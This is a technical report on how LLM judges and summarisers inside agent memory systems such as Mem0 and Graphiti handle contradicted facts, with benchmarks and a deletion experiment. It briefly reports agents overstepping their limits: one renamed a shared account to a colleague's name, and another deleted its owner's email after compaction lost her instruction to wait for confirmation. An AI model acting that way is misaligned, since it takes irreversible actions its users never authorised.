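# Reliability and constrained use of LLM judges and summarisers in agent systems

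## What judges and summarisers do inside an agent

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or buying things, and uses each result to choose what to do next. In many agents, an acting model chooses the tool calls and writes the replies, while auxiliary models do narrower jobs. A judge returns a verdict, for example on whether two remembered facts conflict or whether an attempt succeeded. A summariser shortens a long text, and the agent then uses the summary in place of the original. Neither calls tools, but the acting model later reads the text they produce, so a wrong verdict or a bad summary can lead to a wrong action. Whether it does depends largely on where the judge or summariser is placed in the agent and on what the surrounding program does with its output.

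### The agent loop

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of state. The model retains nothing between calls, so it has only what it learned in training and the text the harness passes to it. That text must fit into the context window, a fixed maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per request. According to *Managing Context & Compaction*, Docker's guide to its agent software, the standing instructions, the tool definitions and every earlier message, tool call and tool result count against this limit. When a request exceeds the limit, the provider rejects it and the session stalls.

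Whatever has to outlast the window goes into a memory store, a set of records outside the window from which the harness retrieves a few at each step. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as two equations. The first gives the action at step $t$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input that has just arrived, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. $M_t$ is the agent's memory at that step and $R$ is the operation that reads from it, so $R(M_t, x_t)$ is the part of memory that the harness retrieves for this particular input. The goals in force are $g_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ turns all of this into the action $a_t$; in practice it is the acting model, with its trained parameters $\theta$. The second equation gives the memory that the next step will start from:

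$$M_{t+1} = U\big(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t\big)$$

$U$ is the operation that writes to memory and manages it. It takes the old memory, the input and the action, together with the feedback $o_t$ that came back from the environment and $r_t$, any signal that resembles a reward. Du stresses that $U$ does much more than append. It may summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete. Judges and summarisers do their work inside $U$, and substituting the second equation into the first shows how that work gets out:

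$$a_{t+1} = \pi_\theta\big(x_{t+1},\; R(U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),\, x_{t+1}),\; g_{t+1}\big)$$

The next action depends on what $U$ produced and what $R$ retrieves. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish the whole store from the part retrieved at one step. This matters in practice because a correct, intact record has no influence if retrieval misses it. They also treat the action as a random draw from probabilities that the model computes. On that reading, a wrong memory makes a wrong action more likely but does not guarantee one.

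### Where the judge and the summariser sit

A contradiction judge runs when a new fact arrives. The harness retrieves the most similar stored facts and asks a model how they relate to the new one. One such prompt, printed in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), allows four verdicts: duplicate, merge, contradict and novel. On "contradict", the system marks the old fact as superseded and stores the new one as current. This system calls the judge only as a fallback, while other designs use it for every write and differ in what a verdict can change. *AMA* (2026), a memory system built from several cooperating models, normally edits the old entry when it detects a conflict, such as outdated location data. It permanently deletes an entry only if the user asks it to forget or the entry is older than a set limit. The ERASE method, which *StaleBench* (2026) tests, gives the model more discretion.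 It retrieves the five nearest stored facts for each incoming statement, and a single model call decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one.

Agents use summarisers for compaction and consolidation. In compaction, the summariser replaces earlier conversation and tool results with a summary when the context window fills up. Docker's software does this by default at 90% of the window. Letta, another agent platform, by default summarises roughly the oldest 30% of the messages and leaves the rest word for word, according to its documentation page *Compaction (summarization)*. In consolidation, the summariser rewrites conversations or past attempts as short entries in the memory store for later sessions.

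Summarisers differ in whether they keep the original text. LangChain, which publishes widely used agent software, notes that its standard summarising component discards the messages it replaces, with no way to recover them. Its Deep Agents variant first saves them to a file and puts the file's location in the summary, so the acting model can reopen the old conversation. The saved file helps only if something in the summary prompts the model to open it.

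### State updates and consequential actions

Everything described so far is a state update, meaning that it changes what the agent has stored or sees in its context but has no direct effect outside the agent. A consequential action is a tool call whose outside effects are hard or expensive to undo, such as deleting mail, paying, or granting someone access. Many tool calls are neither; a web search, for example, changes nothing outside the agent that anyone would need to repair.

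Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example of both kinds of change. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring a checkpoint would remove the agent's false belief that it had asked the right person, because that belief was part of its own state, but the account would stay renamed because it was in a shared system.

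A judge confined to state updates is safe only until the acting model reads the database record it changed, even though an engineer can always restore that record.

### A parcel for a user who has moved

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, gives the example of a user who tells her agent "I live in Boston" on 1 January and "I moved to Austin" on 1 February. Suppose that in March she asks the agent to order a lamp and have it sent to her home, without naming the city because she has already told the agent where she lives.

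The agent takes three steps to get from her February message to the delivery label. A resolver, here the contradiction judge, marks each stored fact as current or out of date. Assembly, usually plain code, selects the facts that enter the acting model's context and sets their form. The generator, here the acting model, reads that context and fills in the order.

If the judge labels Boston as out of date, assembly passes on only the move to Austin, and the lamp goes to Austin.

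Now suppose the judge gets the pair the wrong way round and labels Austin as out of date. Removing a fact that is still true because of such a verdict is a false drop. The acting model then sees only the Boston address and sends the lamp there. The judge has made two mistakes, since it also kept Boston as current, but the loss of Austin is the decisive one because nothing left in the context suggests that Boston might be wrong or prompts the model to check.

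In a false keep, the judge finds no conflict, and Boston remains as a current fact next to Austin. The acting model may infer that a move overrides an earlier residence, ask her, or get it wrong. In Vinayaka's illustration, a model given both sentences in a row, without labels, answered "Boston". The same mistake can happen less visibly if retrieval returns the Boston record and misses the Austin one. The acting model then has the same context as after a false drop, although the right answer is still in the store.

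| The judge's verdict | What the acting model reads | Delivery address |
|---|---|---|
| Boston is out of date (correct) | Austin | Austin |
| Austin is out of date (false drop) | Boston | Boston |
| No conflict (false keep) | Boston and Austin | Either, unless the agent asks |

From the table, the false drop looks like the worse error, and Vinayaka's measurements support this. An agent can also fail after a correct verdict. The facts behind the answer "Boston" were labelled correctly, but context assembly ignored the labels. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates a stored memory, likewise found that a model can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new fact.

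False drops can also remove facts that were never in dispute. In the *StaleBench* test of ERASE, the model processed 329 statements and made 147 deletions and 88 rewrites. For 13.3% of the facts, no version was left among the records that retrieval returned. The model had deleted facts about people or things unrelated to the new statement. In the parcel example, the model would process the move to Austin and delete the record that the user's sister lives in Boston, and nobody would notice until that record was needed.

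The error can spread beyond the label. The shop's confirmation, with its Boston address, is feedback from the environment, the $o_t$ of the second equation, and may itself be stored as a memory such as "last order delivered to Boston". In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) study how a faulty record supports a claim, which shapes a tool plan and an answer, which in turn leave new records behind. Deleting the original fault leaves these descendants active. Their repair method traces the descendants and recomputes what depended on them, but they state that it cannot undo an irreversible effect outside the agent, such as a lamp already on a truck.

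A small test in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) suggests that whether a capable acting model catches the mistake depends on what else it can still see. The test involved altering memory entries by hand during runs that had otherwise succeeded. When the agent still had its working history, it often noticed a change made partway through, though not reliably. When the altered fact was one the agent had written before a context reset, it never recovered, because the evidence against the altered fact was gone. The test was qualitative and gives no rates.

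However, agents don't always correct a mistaken belief when evidence against it survives. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, a message or tool result had contradicted the mistaken belief while there was still time to correct it, but the agents used that warning in only about one in eight of those runs. A language model did the annotation, and because the sample includes only failed runs, the figures cannot show how often such evidence prevents a failure.

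### Omission, corruption and invention

A summary can leave out something that mattered (omission), change something that was in the source (corruption), or add something that was not there (invention, which most papers call hallucination). If a summary of the user's conversations fails to mention her move, wrongly says she moved from Austin to Boston, or invents a preference for having parcels sent to her office, the lamp could go to the wrong address.

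*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases from agents that consolidate text into a store. One agent read that a church's mosaics had not survived and stored that a visitor had described them as lively, which reverses the meaning. Another read a list of sample voice commands, each with a category label, and stored as fact that the user had added an email address to his contacts and checked the price of Shell stock. The user had done neither, so this memory is a poor basis for acting on his behalf.

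Omission is by far the most common of these errors, because summarising means leaving things out. In the system that Yang and colleagues trained to avoid all three, 8.08% of memory updates still contained a major omission, while 0.14% contained corrupted information and 0.01% contained invented information. Their reported improvement implies an omission rate of about 13.5% for the best competing system. GPT-4o-mini, itself an LLM judge, graded the updates, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

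*HaluMem* (Yang et al., 2025), a benchmark that checks individual memory operations against annotated answers, reports similar results. The eight systems it lists missed between 49% and 94% of the required updates to existing memories, while wrong or invented updates stayed below 5%. A missed update amounts to a false keep, because Boston stays on file when nothing replaces it.

Repeated summarising makes omission worse. Du describes an agent whose history is summarised several times in a week. An instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly", may survive the first round but be gone by the third because it came up only once. The case is an illustration, but Du says it mirrors problems reported in deployed assistants. Such an instruction is a side constraint, a standing rule about how the agent may do its task, and losing one can be harmful. In February 2026,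 an agent deleted its owner's email after, by her account, it lost her instruction to wait for confirmation during compaction.

Errors in an agent's memory can also survive repeated rewriting, even when the input includes new observations that contradict them. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house. The agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the memory corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim remained through further updates, even though the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty, and the room later became wrong again.

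### Why cheaper models do this work

A contradiction judge may run on every write; in the *StaleBench* test, ERASE needed one model call for each incoming statement. Compaction is less frequent, but Docker calls it the most expensive call in a session because it happens when the context is at its largest. Docker sees little reason to use the main reasoning model for it, and its sample configuration uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the acting model and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the summariser.

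Letta makes a similar choice by default. Unless the developer names a summariser, it uses Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the provider. A sample configuration from Mem0, a memory product, uses GPT-5 mini, and Google's *Compress agent context for performance* shows a Gemini Flash model writing the summaries. Samples and defaults are weak evidence of what companies run, but many developers presumably leave them unchanged.

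Not every system follows this practice. The summarising tool in *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, uses the agent's own model unless the developer names another. Using a smaller model also has a known risk. Zep's *llm configuration*, the setup guide for the memory system Graphiti, advises developers who use the model host Groq to avoid smaller models, since these may extract facts inaccurately or return output in a format the system cannot read. The harness can detect malformed output, but it will store an inaccurate fact that is in the right format.

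## How Mem0 and Graphiti handle a contradicted fact

Mem0's 2025 design and Graphiti both use a model to detect conflicts between new and stored facts. When the model found a conflict, Mem0 could delete the stored fact, whereas Graphiti only adds an end date to it. Mem0 dropped this model check in 2026 and now keeps both facts.

### Mem0's original write path

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a write path with two phases. The extraction phase starts when a new pair of messages arrives, usually a user message and the agent's reply. The program gives a model the pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation, and the model lists the facts worth keeping. A separate process refreshes the summary from time to time, so this design has a summariser upstream of its judge.

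In the update phase, the program handles the extracted facts one at a time. It turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and fetches the ten nearest stored memories. A model reads the fact alongside these memories and picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. The program then carries out the operation. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both extracted the facts and chose the operations.

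The appendix gives the operations as pseudocode. If $M$ is the store, $f$ the new fact and $m_i$ the stored memory it concerns, the two that can lose information are:

$$\text{DELETE: } M' = M \setminus \{m_i\} \qquad\qquad \text{UPDATE: } M' = (M \setminus \{m_i\}) \cup \{f\}$$

DELETE removes the contradicted memory without adding the new fact. UPDATE replaces the old fact with the new one, but only if the new one contains more information, and the pseudocode doesn't define how to compare them. If the program followed the pseudocode literally, correctly judging that "I moved to Austin" contradicts "I live in Boston" would leave the store with no address. The pseudocode may simplify what the program did, but either way, DELETE removes the old memory and the procedure doesn't keep a copy.

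Chhikara and colleagues also built a variant that stores facts as a graph. In this variant, a model marks a contradicted relationship as invalid, but the program keeps it so that the agent can still reason about the past.

### Mem0 since April 2026

Mem0 no longer asks a model to choose among the four operations. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information that mattered later. Now a single model call extracts the new facts, and the program adds each one as a separate record.

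According to Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, the program still fetches ten related memories first, but only to help the model avoid repeating them. A hash, a fingerprint of the exact text, then catches word-for-word duplicates. Mem0 also removed support for the external graph databases the graph variant relied on. An independent code review, also titled *Mem0* (2026), found the same add-only path in the source code on 30 May 2026. Entries from 25 September in Releasebot's *mem0 Release Notes* (2026) still describe writes as additions.

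The guide for Mem0's hosted product, *Platform*, gives an example much like the Boston and Austin one, in which a user moves from New York to San Francisco and the system keeps both facts with their place in time. Writes no longer involve a verdict that could cause a false drop. But every outdated fact stays in the store, as it would after a false keep, so retrieval has to rank the current address first. Mem0 has since worked on the ranking. Release notes in Mem0's *Platform* (2026) list a feature called Temporal Reasoning on 13 May, which Mem0 describes as giving each memory a time signature and tracking states that change, such as a person's city or job.

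Mem0's own benchmark results are mixed. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, the score on questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 with the new algorithm. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, contradiction resolution scored 35.7 at one million tokens, the lowest of ten categories, and 32.5 at ten million. Mem0 gives no BEAM scores for the old algorithm, so it is unclear whether dropping the judge made Mem0 worse at resolving contradictions. Mem0 also rebuilt retrieval in the same release, so the LongMemEval gain can't be credited to dropping the judge alone.

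The release could also make an error harder to correct, because Mem0 now stores facts that the agent states, such as "I've booked your flight", and gives them the same weight as what the user says. If the agent sends the lamp to Boston and says so, Mem0 stores that statement as a newer record than the user's message about Austin.

### Graphiti's dated facts

Graphiti is the open-source engine behind Zep, a commercial memory service. It first saves each incoming message unchanged, as an "episode" (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). A model then extracts entities, such as people and cities, and the facts that connect them. Each fact becomes an edge, which is a labelled link between two entities. For example, an edge labelled "lives in" might link the user to Boston. Each edge keeps a reference to the episode it came from.

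Each edge in Graphiti can have four timestamps. Two record when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. The other two show when Graphiti recorded the fact and when it marked the fact as no longer current. If someone moves in February and Graphiti records the move in March, the edge can hold both dates.

When a new edge arrives, the program searches for related edges and asks a model which of them the new fact contradicts. Ordinary code does the rest. If the contradicting facts overlap in time, the code ends the old one at the moment the new one began:

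$$t_{\text{invalid}}^{\text{old}} \leftarrow t_{\text{valid}}^{\text{new}}$$

It also records the current time as when the system retired the edge, according to Mintlify's *Temporal model*, a documentation page on Graphiti. The edge stays in the graph. After the user's message of 1 February, the store lists Boston as valid from 1 January to 1 February and Austin as valid from 1 February onwards.

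The model does less in Graphiti than in Mem0's original design. It can identify a conflict, but it can't choose to delete a fact. Nor does it decide which fact takes priority, because Graphiti always favours the new information. MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory* includes a short code sketch of this division of labour, in which the program closes a fact only if its period is still open and began before the new fact's. This check prevents a judge's mistake from closing the Austin fact in favour of Boston, because Boston's period began in January and Austin's in February.

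That could happen only if the dates were wrong, and a model supplies those too. Graphiti's extraction prompt tells it to date a fact written in the present tense from the message's own timestamp. Suppose that in March the user pastes in an old form that reads "I live in Boston". If the extracting model takes this as a new statement, it gives Boston a start date in March. The judge then correctly reports a conflict with Austin, the code correctly closes Austin, and the lamp goes to the wrong city.

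The acting model also has to use the dates. Zep's retrieval returns each fact with its date range, and Rasmussen and colleagues compared this with giving the model the full conversation history. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2% to 83.3% but lowered the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 76.9% to 74.4%. The researchers suggest that less capable models may need more help to understand the temporal data. The differences are small, but they are a reason for caution when pairing a dated store with a smaller acting model.

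### What survives a wrong verdict

In this example, the store also contains the fact that the user's sister lives in Boston. The table shows what each system holds after the message about Austin, depending on how the model judges that message. The entries for Mem0's original design follow the published pseudocode.

| The model's verdict | Mem0 in 2025 | Mem0 now | Graphiti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin replaces the user's Boston address (correct) | Boston disappears; Austin needs a separate add | No verdict; both addresses stay | Boston ends on 1 February; Austin is current |
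| No conflict (false keep) | Both addresses stay after an add; only Boston stays after "do nothing" | No verdict; both addresses stay | Both addresses count as current |
| Austin contradicts the sister's address (false drop) | The sister's record disappears | No verdict; the record stays | The sister's record ends on 1 February but stays in the graph |

Graphiti does best in the last row because both the edge and the original message survive. A developer can undo the error by clearing the edge's end date, which Zep's software allows, according to Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes*. The system also records which episodes led it to invalidate an edge, according to a conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026), so a developer can find the message responsible.

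Until someone investigates, though, the acting model may read that the sister's time in Boston ended on 1 February. This false record could be worse than a missing one. An agent with no address for the sister has a reason to ask for one, but an agent that reads a precise end date has no reason to doubt it.

### Why a similarity score cannot replace the judge

Graphiti and Mem0's original design both call a model to compare facts. It would be cheaper to compare the embeddings that the program has already computed, treating a very close pair as a repeat and a somewhat less close pair as a change. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, a preprint whose author develops the memory product MemStrata, tests this idea by measuring the cosine similarity of 98 pairs of facts with known relationships. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

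| Relationship to the stored fact | Pairs | Mean similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds detail to it (merge) | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884 to 0.986 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534 to 1.000 |
| Repeats it (duplicate) | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489 to 1.000 |
| Unrelated (novel) | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408 to 0.615 |

Contradictions were on average slightly closer to the original than repeats were. This makes sense because "the service runs on port 8080" differs from "the service runs on port 8000" by one digit, while a paraphrase of the same fact may change most of the words. At least one contradicting pair had a similarity of 1.000, the same as an exact copy.

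The two means differ by only 0.012, on a few dozen pairs and with a single embedding model, so this doesn't establish that contradictions are closer in general. The overlap matters more, because a threshold works only if the two groups lie apart, and here their ranges almost coincide. The best precision any threshold reached for recognising duplicates was 0.667, so one in three of the pairs it accepted was not a duplicate. The preprint sets 0.95 as the minimum for a safe automatic rule. It also reports an AUROC of 0.59, a measure of how well a score ranks one group above another, where 0.5 is chance. However, the abstract describes this as separating contradictions from duplicates, while the results section describes it as separating duplicates from everything else, so the means and ranges are better evidence.

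Embedding similarity is still useful for finding candidates. Unrelated facts scored much lower than the other groups, so an embedding search can narrow thousands of records to the few worth comparing.

### The case for model judgement

*MEMREFINE* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a program and an LLM judge to shrink an existing memory store to a fixed size. At each step, the program picks the most similar pair of entries that the judge has not yet examined, and the judge decides whether to delete one, merge the two or keep both. If the judge keeps both, the program records the decision and moves on to the next pair. The process stops when the store fits the size limit or no pairs are left. The store may still be too large at that point, because Kim and colleagues treat losing a unique fact as worse than missing the limit.

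Kim and colleagues tested the compressed stores on questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, scoring answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. With a graph-based store, F1 was 0.401 before compression, 0.390 at half the size and 0.363 at 30% of the size. With a store that Mem0 had built, the corresponding scores were 0.283, 0.276 and 0.251. On conversations about ten times as long, F1 with the graph-based store fell more, from 0.205 to 0.166 at 30%. They report that the judge also beat fixed rules based on similarity or graph structure when the budget was tight.

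This is good evidence that a model can tell redundant entries from merely similar ones, but weaker evidence that it can handle contradictions. MemRefine sorts every pair as redundant, complementary or distinct, and "lives in Boston" and "lives in Austin" don't fit any of these well. They are about the same thing, so they aren't distinct in the intended sense, but neither repeats nor completes the other. Merging them into "moved from Boston to Austin" would be a good result, but deleting the newer entry as redundant would be a false drop that no one can reverse from the compressed store. A single mistake of this kind would barely change an F1 score averaged over nearly 2,000 questions.

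### The case for a fixed rule

MemStrata instead removes the model from the decision wherever it can. It writes a suitable fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (service, port, 8000). If a new triple has the same subject and relation but a different object, the program retires the old one without using a similarity score or a model's verdict. The retired fact stays in the database with its dates.

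*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* compares this rule with ordinary retrieval on four sets of 20 to 30 scenarios, in which a function name, a configuration value, a software version or a programming interface changes. The old and new statements are identical except for the changed value, so no word like "deprecated" reveals which is current. A small local model answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly with the rule, compared with 20% to 47% with ordinary retrieval. When the model couldn't decline to answer, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in at most 3% with the rule. A version that relied on similarity plus an LLM judge was 35% to 65% accurate.

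Removing the rule while keeping everything else dropped average accuracy from 0.99 to 0.33, so the rule accounts for the gain on these tests. But the tests suit the rule very well, because every scenario is a template with one value that changes. The preprint acknowledges that with messier language, extraction quality becomes the limiting factor. For example, a program might store "I live in Boston" under the relation "lives in" and "I moved to Austin" under "moved to". The relations differ, so the rule finds no conflict and makes a false keep. The rule can also retire a fact that is still true. If someone says that she speaks Spanish and later that she speaks French, a rule that allows only one object per relation retires Spanish. MemStrata restricts the rule to relations with a single value that can change, but a person or a program has to decide which relations those are. The comparison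 with an LLM judge also used small models on consumer hardware, and a stronger judge might do better.

### Thirteen places to put the model, or leave it out

Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, compares thirteen configurations of memory systems to find where in the pipeline a model helps. The main test has 385 cases designed to be difficult. In each, the system stores some facts, receives a command to replace or remove something, and then answers a search. A case passes if the top ten results contain the text that should remain and none of the text that should be gone. The test uses simple text matching for scoring, so no LLM judge's errors affect the results.

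Systems that used no model for these commands did well on cases that depended on wording or dates. However, they passed at most 5% of cases in which the same identifier appeared in a different format, such as with different spacing or capitalisation, and none in which a name appeared in two scripts. Word matching therefore misses a fact that should be removed if that fact is written differently, a weakness separate from that of embeddings.

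A model that cleans up facts as they enter the store passed every formatting case. It failed every case with two nearly identical identifiers, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x, where a command about one must not change the other. It also failed every case in which one sentence contained two facts, such as "she lives in Boston and is allergic to nuts", where replacing the address must not delete the allergy.

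Calling the model at the time of the change worked best. The model receives the command and the candidate records, and returns a structured answer identifying which records the command covers. This raised the pass rate from about 70% to between 93% and 94% on the 345 cases that don't require editing part of a sentence. Each command took about 2.3 seconds instead of a fraction of a second, but searches were no slower. The whole run of 385 cases cost about $0.17.

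One reason to discount these figures somewhat is that Yang developed one of the tested stores. Another is that DeepSeek-V3 drafted 253 of the cases and was also the model under test. The improvement was larger on the cases that people wrote by hand, which is evidence against a hidden advantage from the shared model. On 77 further cases by four outside contributors, however, the improvement fell to 12–18 percentage points and pass rates to 28–51%. Yang did not test Zep.

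The test also tells the model to replace or remove something, so the model only has to find the right record. In the Boston example, the user mentions a move without asking the agent to forget anything, and the judge has to infer that something should change. High scores on the test therefore don't show that a model can be trusted to decide when a record should be replaced or removed.

### When neither fact is wrong

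All of these designs assume that one of two conflicting facts should prevail, and most assume it is the newer one. Suppose a user spends summers in Boston and winters in Austin. Each time she mentions where she is, Graphiti may mark the other address as no longer valid, and Mem0's original judge might delete it. Either action would follow the designers' instructions but lose the seasonal pattern.

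*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of such cases. It has 541 conflicts across 40 invented people, and each question omits the detail that would settle the conflict. In 193 cases, the right answer depends on context. For example, the fastest way to reach a colleague depends on the colleague's current work situation. In another 121, a person keeps starting and abandoning a habit, so the latest record may describe only a passing phase. In the remaining 227, sources disagree, as when someone preparing an insurance claim has a written policy and a verbal promise of an exception to it.

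Since no answer is uniquely right, a model grades whether the agent noticed the conflict, explained it, expressed suitable confidence, asked for the missing detail and kept to the stored evidence. Agents given complete, curated memories were better at noticing conflicts than at adjusting their recommendations or asking a useful question. When a memory system first had to extract the facts from conversations, it often kept the topic of a fact but lost the context, time or source that explained why it differed from another one. If the memory no longer shows that a user could be in either Boston or Austin this month, the agent can't know to ask which.

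The researchers also found that fixed policies, such as always picking one record or always answering cautiously, worked poorly. Their alternative has the model first identify what is unresolved and then choose a response, such as committing to an answer, giving a conditional one, asking the user, or putting off the decision. They argue that the choice should depend on the stakes. If the user asks about the weather, the agent can give the forecast for both cities. If she orders a lamp, it should ask where to send it, because answering takes her a few seconds and a parcel sent to the wrong city is much more trouble.

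Asking works only if the store can represent an unresolved conflict. Cognee, another memory product, can do this. In the worked example in Cognee's *Contradiction handling*, one stored fact gives a budget of 2 million euros and another gives 5 million. The system links them as contradictory, and the agent reports the disagreement in its answer. A user then gives that answer the top rating, which raises the weight of both facts equally, so the agent still reports the conflict in its next answer. The agent answers 5 million only after someone adds an explicit correction, and the old figure stays in the store with its link.

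## An experiment in deleting facts on a fallible verdict

Whether a memory system should delete a fact based on a judge's verdict depends on how often the judge is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Vinayaka studied both by starting with correct labels, making a known share of them wrong, and measuring how the answers changed.

### How the test works

The test set, ValidityMem-530, has 530 questions about 1,936 invented facts, all generated from templates. Each question comes with 9 to 11 candidate facts, including distractors, and the correct label for each. In 40 questions, nothing relevant has changed. The others involve a value that someone replaced (154), a fact that held only for a set period (120), evidence about the past (80), a value that changed and later changed back (100), or an unstated conflict (36), such as a vegetarian later mentioning eating meat.

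Vinayaka varies the labels and the context assembly separately. The candidates stay fixed, so retrieval can't lose a fact, and the same model answers on both sides of each comparison. "Flat" assembly gives that model every candidate without labels. Hard deletion leaves out the facts labelled as superseded or expired, and keeps historical facts only for questions about the past. The quantity of interest is the difference in accuracy:

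$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{hard deletion}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{flat}}$$

In this experiment, hard deletion removes a fact from the context for one question and doesn't alter any database. If a system deleted the stored record, every later question that needed the fact would be affected in the same way.

With perfect labels, hard deletion raised accuracy on the full set from 0.600 to 0.775 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.558 to 0.760 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 0.583 to 0.817 for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding headings and bullet points while keeping every fact made no measurable difference on the two smaller models, so the benefit came from removing the outdated facts.

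### What wrong labels do

The main experiment simulates a judge of known reliability instead of using a model. Vinayaka takes the correct labels and, with a fixed probability between 0 and 50%, replaces each one with a different label chosen at random. To save money, the experiment uses 204 of the questions, 34 from each of the six situations.

On this subset, hard deletion with perfect labels gained 0.186 for GPT-4o-mini and Haiku and 0.230 for Sonnet. With the least reliable labels tested, it lost between 0.176 and 0.181 for all three models. The gain fell to zero when about 76% of labels were correct for GPT-4o-mini, 67% for Haiku and 69% for Sonnet.

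Vinayaka warns against using these crossing points as a pass mark for judges, and another result in the study shows why. A simple program that ordered statements by date labelled 81% of the facts correctly, yet deleting facts based on its labels gave GPT-4o-mini no gain, whereas random errors at a similar rate had left a gain of about 0.07. The program's main weakness was that it ignored repeated statements, so if someone moved from Boston to Austin and back to Boston, it missed the return. Such errors affect the very fact needed to answer the question, while many random errors affect irrelevant facts.

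Vinayaka therefore tested the two directions of error separately, using Haiku and 150 questions. False drops did more harm than false keeps, as the parcel example would suggest. At an error rate of 20%, deletion gained 0.180 with false keeps and 0.047 with false drops. At 40%, it gained 0.107 with false keeps and lost 0.033 with false drops. The differences were 0.133 at 20% and 0.140 at 40%, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

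Deletion also lowered accuracy on questions that had never needed a judge. When nothing relevant had changed, GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly from the flat context, but deletion at the highest error rate lowered its accuracy on these questions by 0.294. Only questions about a value that had changed back still benefited from deletion.

### Keeping everything but labelling it

If false drops do the most damage, one remedy is to keep every fact and tell the answering model which ones the judge considers out of date. Vinayaka calls this soft retention and tested it on GPT-4o-mini, alongside hard deletion with a new draw of random errors. Both gains in the table are relative to the flat context, which scored 0.623.

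| Labels that are correct | Needed current fact lost under hard deletion | Gain from hard deletion | Gain from soft retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +0.181 | +0.157 |
| 89% | 5% | +0.108 | +0.093 |
| 83% | 9% | +0.074 | +0.054 |
| 74% | 17% | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| 61% | 26% | −0.098 | −0.118 |
| 55% | 28% | −0.123 | −0.118 |

Soft retention always kept the fact needed to answer the question, but it did about as badly as deletion because the answering model follows the labels. If its context lists Boston as current and Austin as superseded, it answers "Boston", even though the context includes the sentence about moving to Austin. The model would have done better with no labels than with bad ones.

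The same could happen with any store that keeps replaced facts and labels them as replaced, as Graphiti does. A more capable model might check the label against the text, but Vinayaka didn't test soft retention on one.

### Testing before deleting

Deletion helps when labels are good and hurts when they are bad, so a developer could measure which case applies before turning deletion on. Vinayaka's calibration gate does this by splitting the 204 questions in half and treating each of the six error rates as a separate deployment. For each one, if hard deletion beats the flat context on the first 102 questions, whose answers are known, the gate uses deletion on the other 102. Otherwise it uses the flat context.

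| Policy | Accuracy over 612 test answers |
|---|---|
| Always flat | 0.569 |
| Always soft retention | 0.583 |
| Always hard deletion | 0.641 |
| Calibration gate | 0.655 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.662 |

The gate got nine more answers right out of 612 than always deleting did. It chose deletion at the three lowest error rates and the flat context at the three highest. Its one mistake was at 30%, where the flat context won the calibration half by one question but deletion did better on the test half. At 20%, it correctly chose deletion, also by one question. About a hundred questions were therefore enough to avoid the large losses at the highest error rates, but too few to settle close cases reliably. To use the gate, someone also has to write or collect questions with known answers that resemble what real users will ask.

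Vinayaka also ran version 2.0.11 of Mem0's open-source software, with Haiku as its internal model, on 102 of the questions. Mem0 scored 0.480, compared with 0.578 for the flat context and 0.745 for deletion with perfect labels. This is weak evidence of how well Mem0 handles contradictions, because Mem0 had to extract and retrieve the facts itself, while in the other two conditions the facts were supplied. Mem0 scored 0.353 on the questions in which nothing had changed, so extraction or retrieval presumably caused much of its shortfall.

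### How much weight the study can bear

A single author created the benchmark, the label errors and the grading program. The grading looks sound, since an annotator who couldn't see the program's verdicts agreed with it on 118 of 120 answers. The invented facts are a bigger concern, because real users mention a move in passing, contradict themselves and joke, and ValidityMem-530 has little of this.

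The random errors are also a limitation, because a real judge doesn't mislabel facts at random. The date-ordering program suggests that systematic errors can be worse than random ones at the same overall accuracy. If so, the main results make deletion look better than it is.

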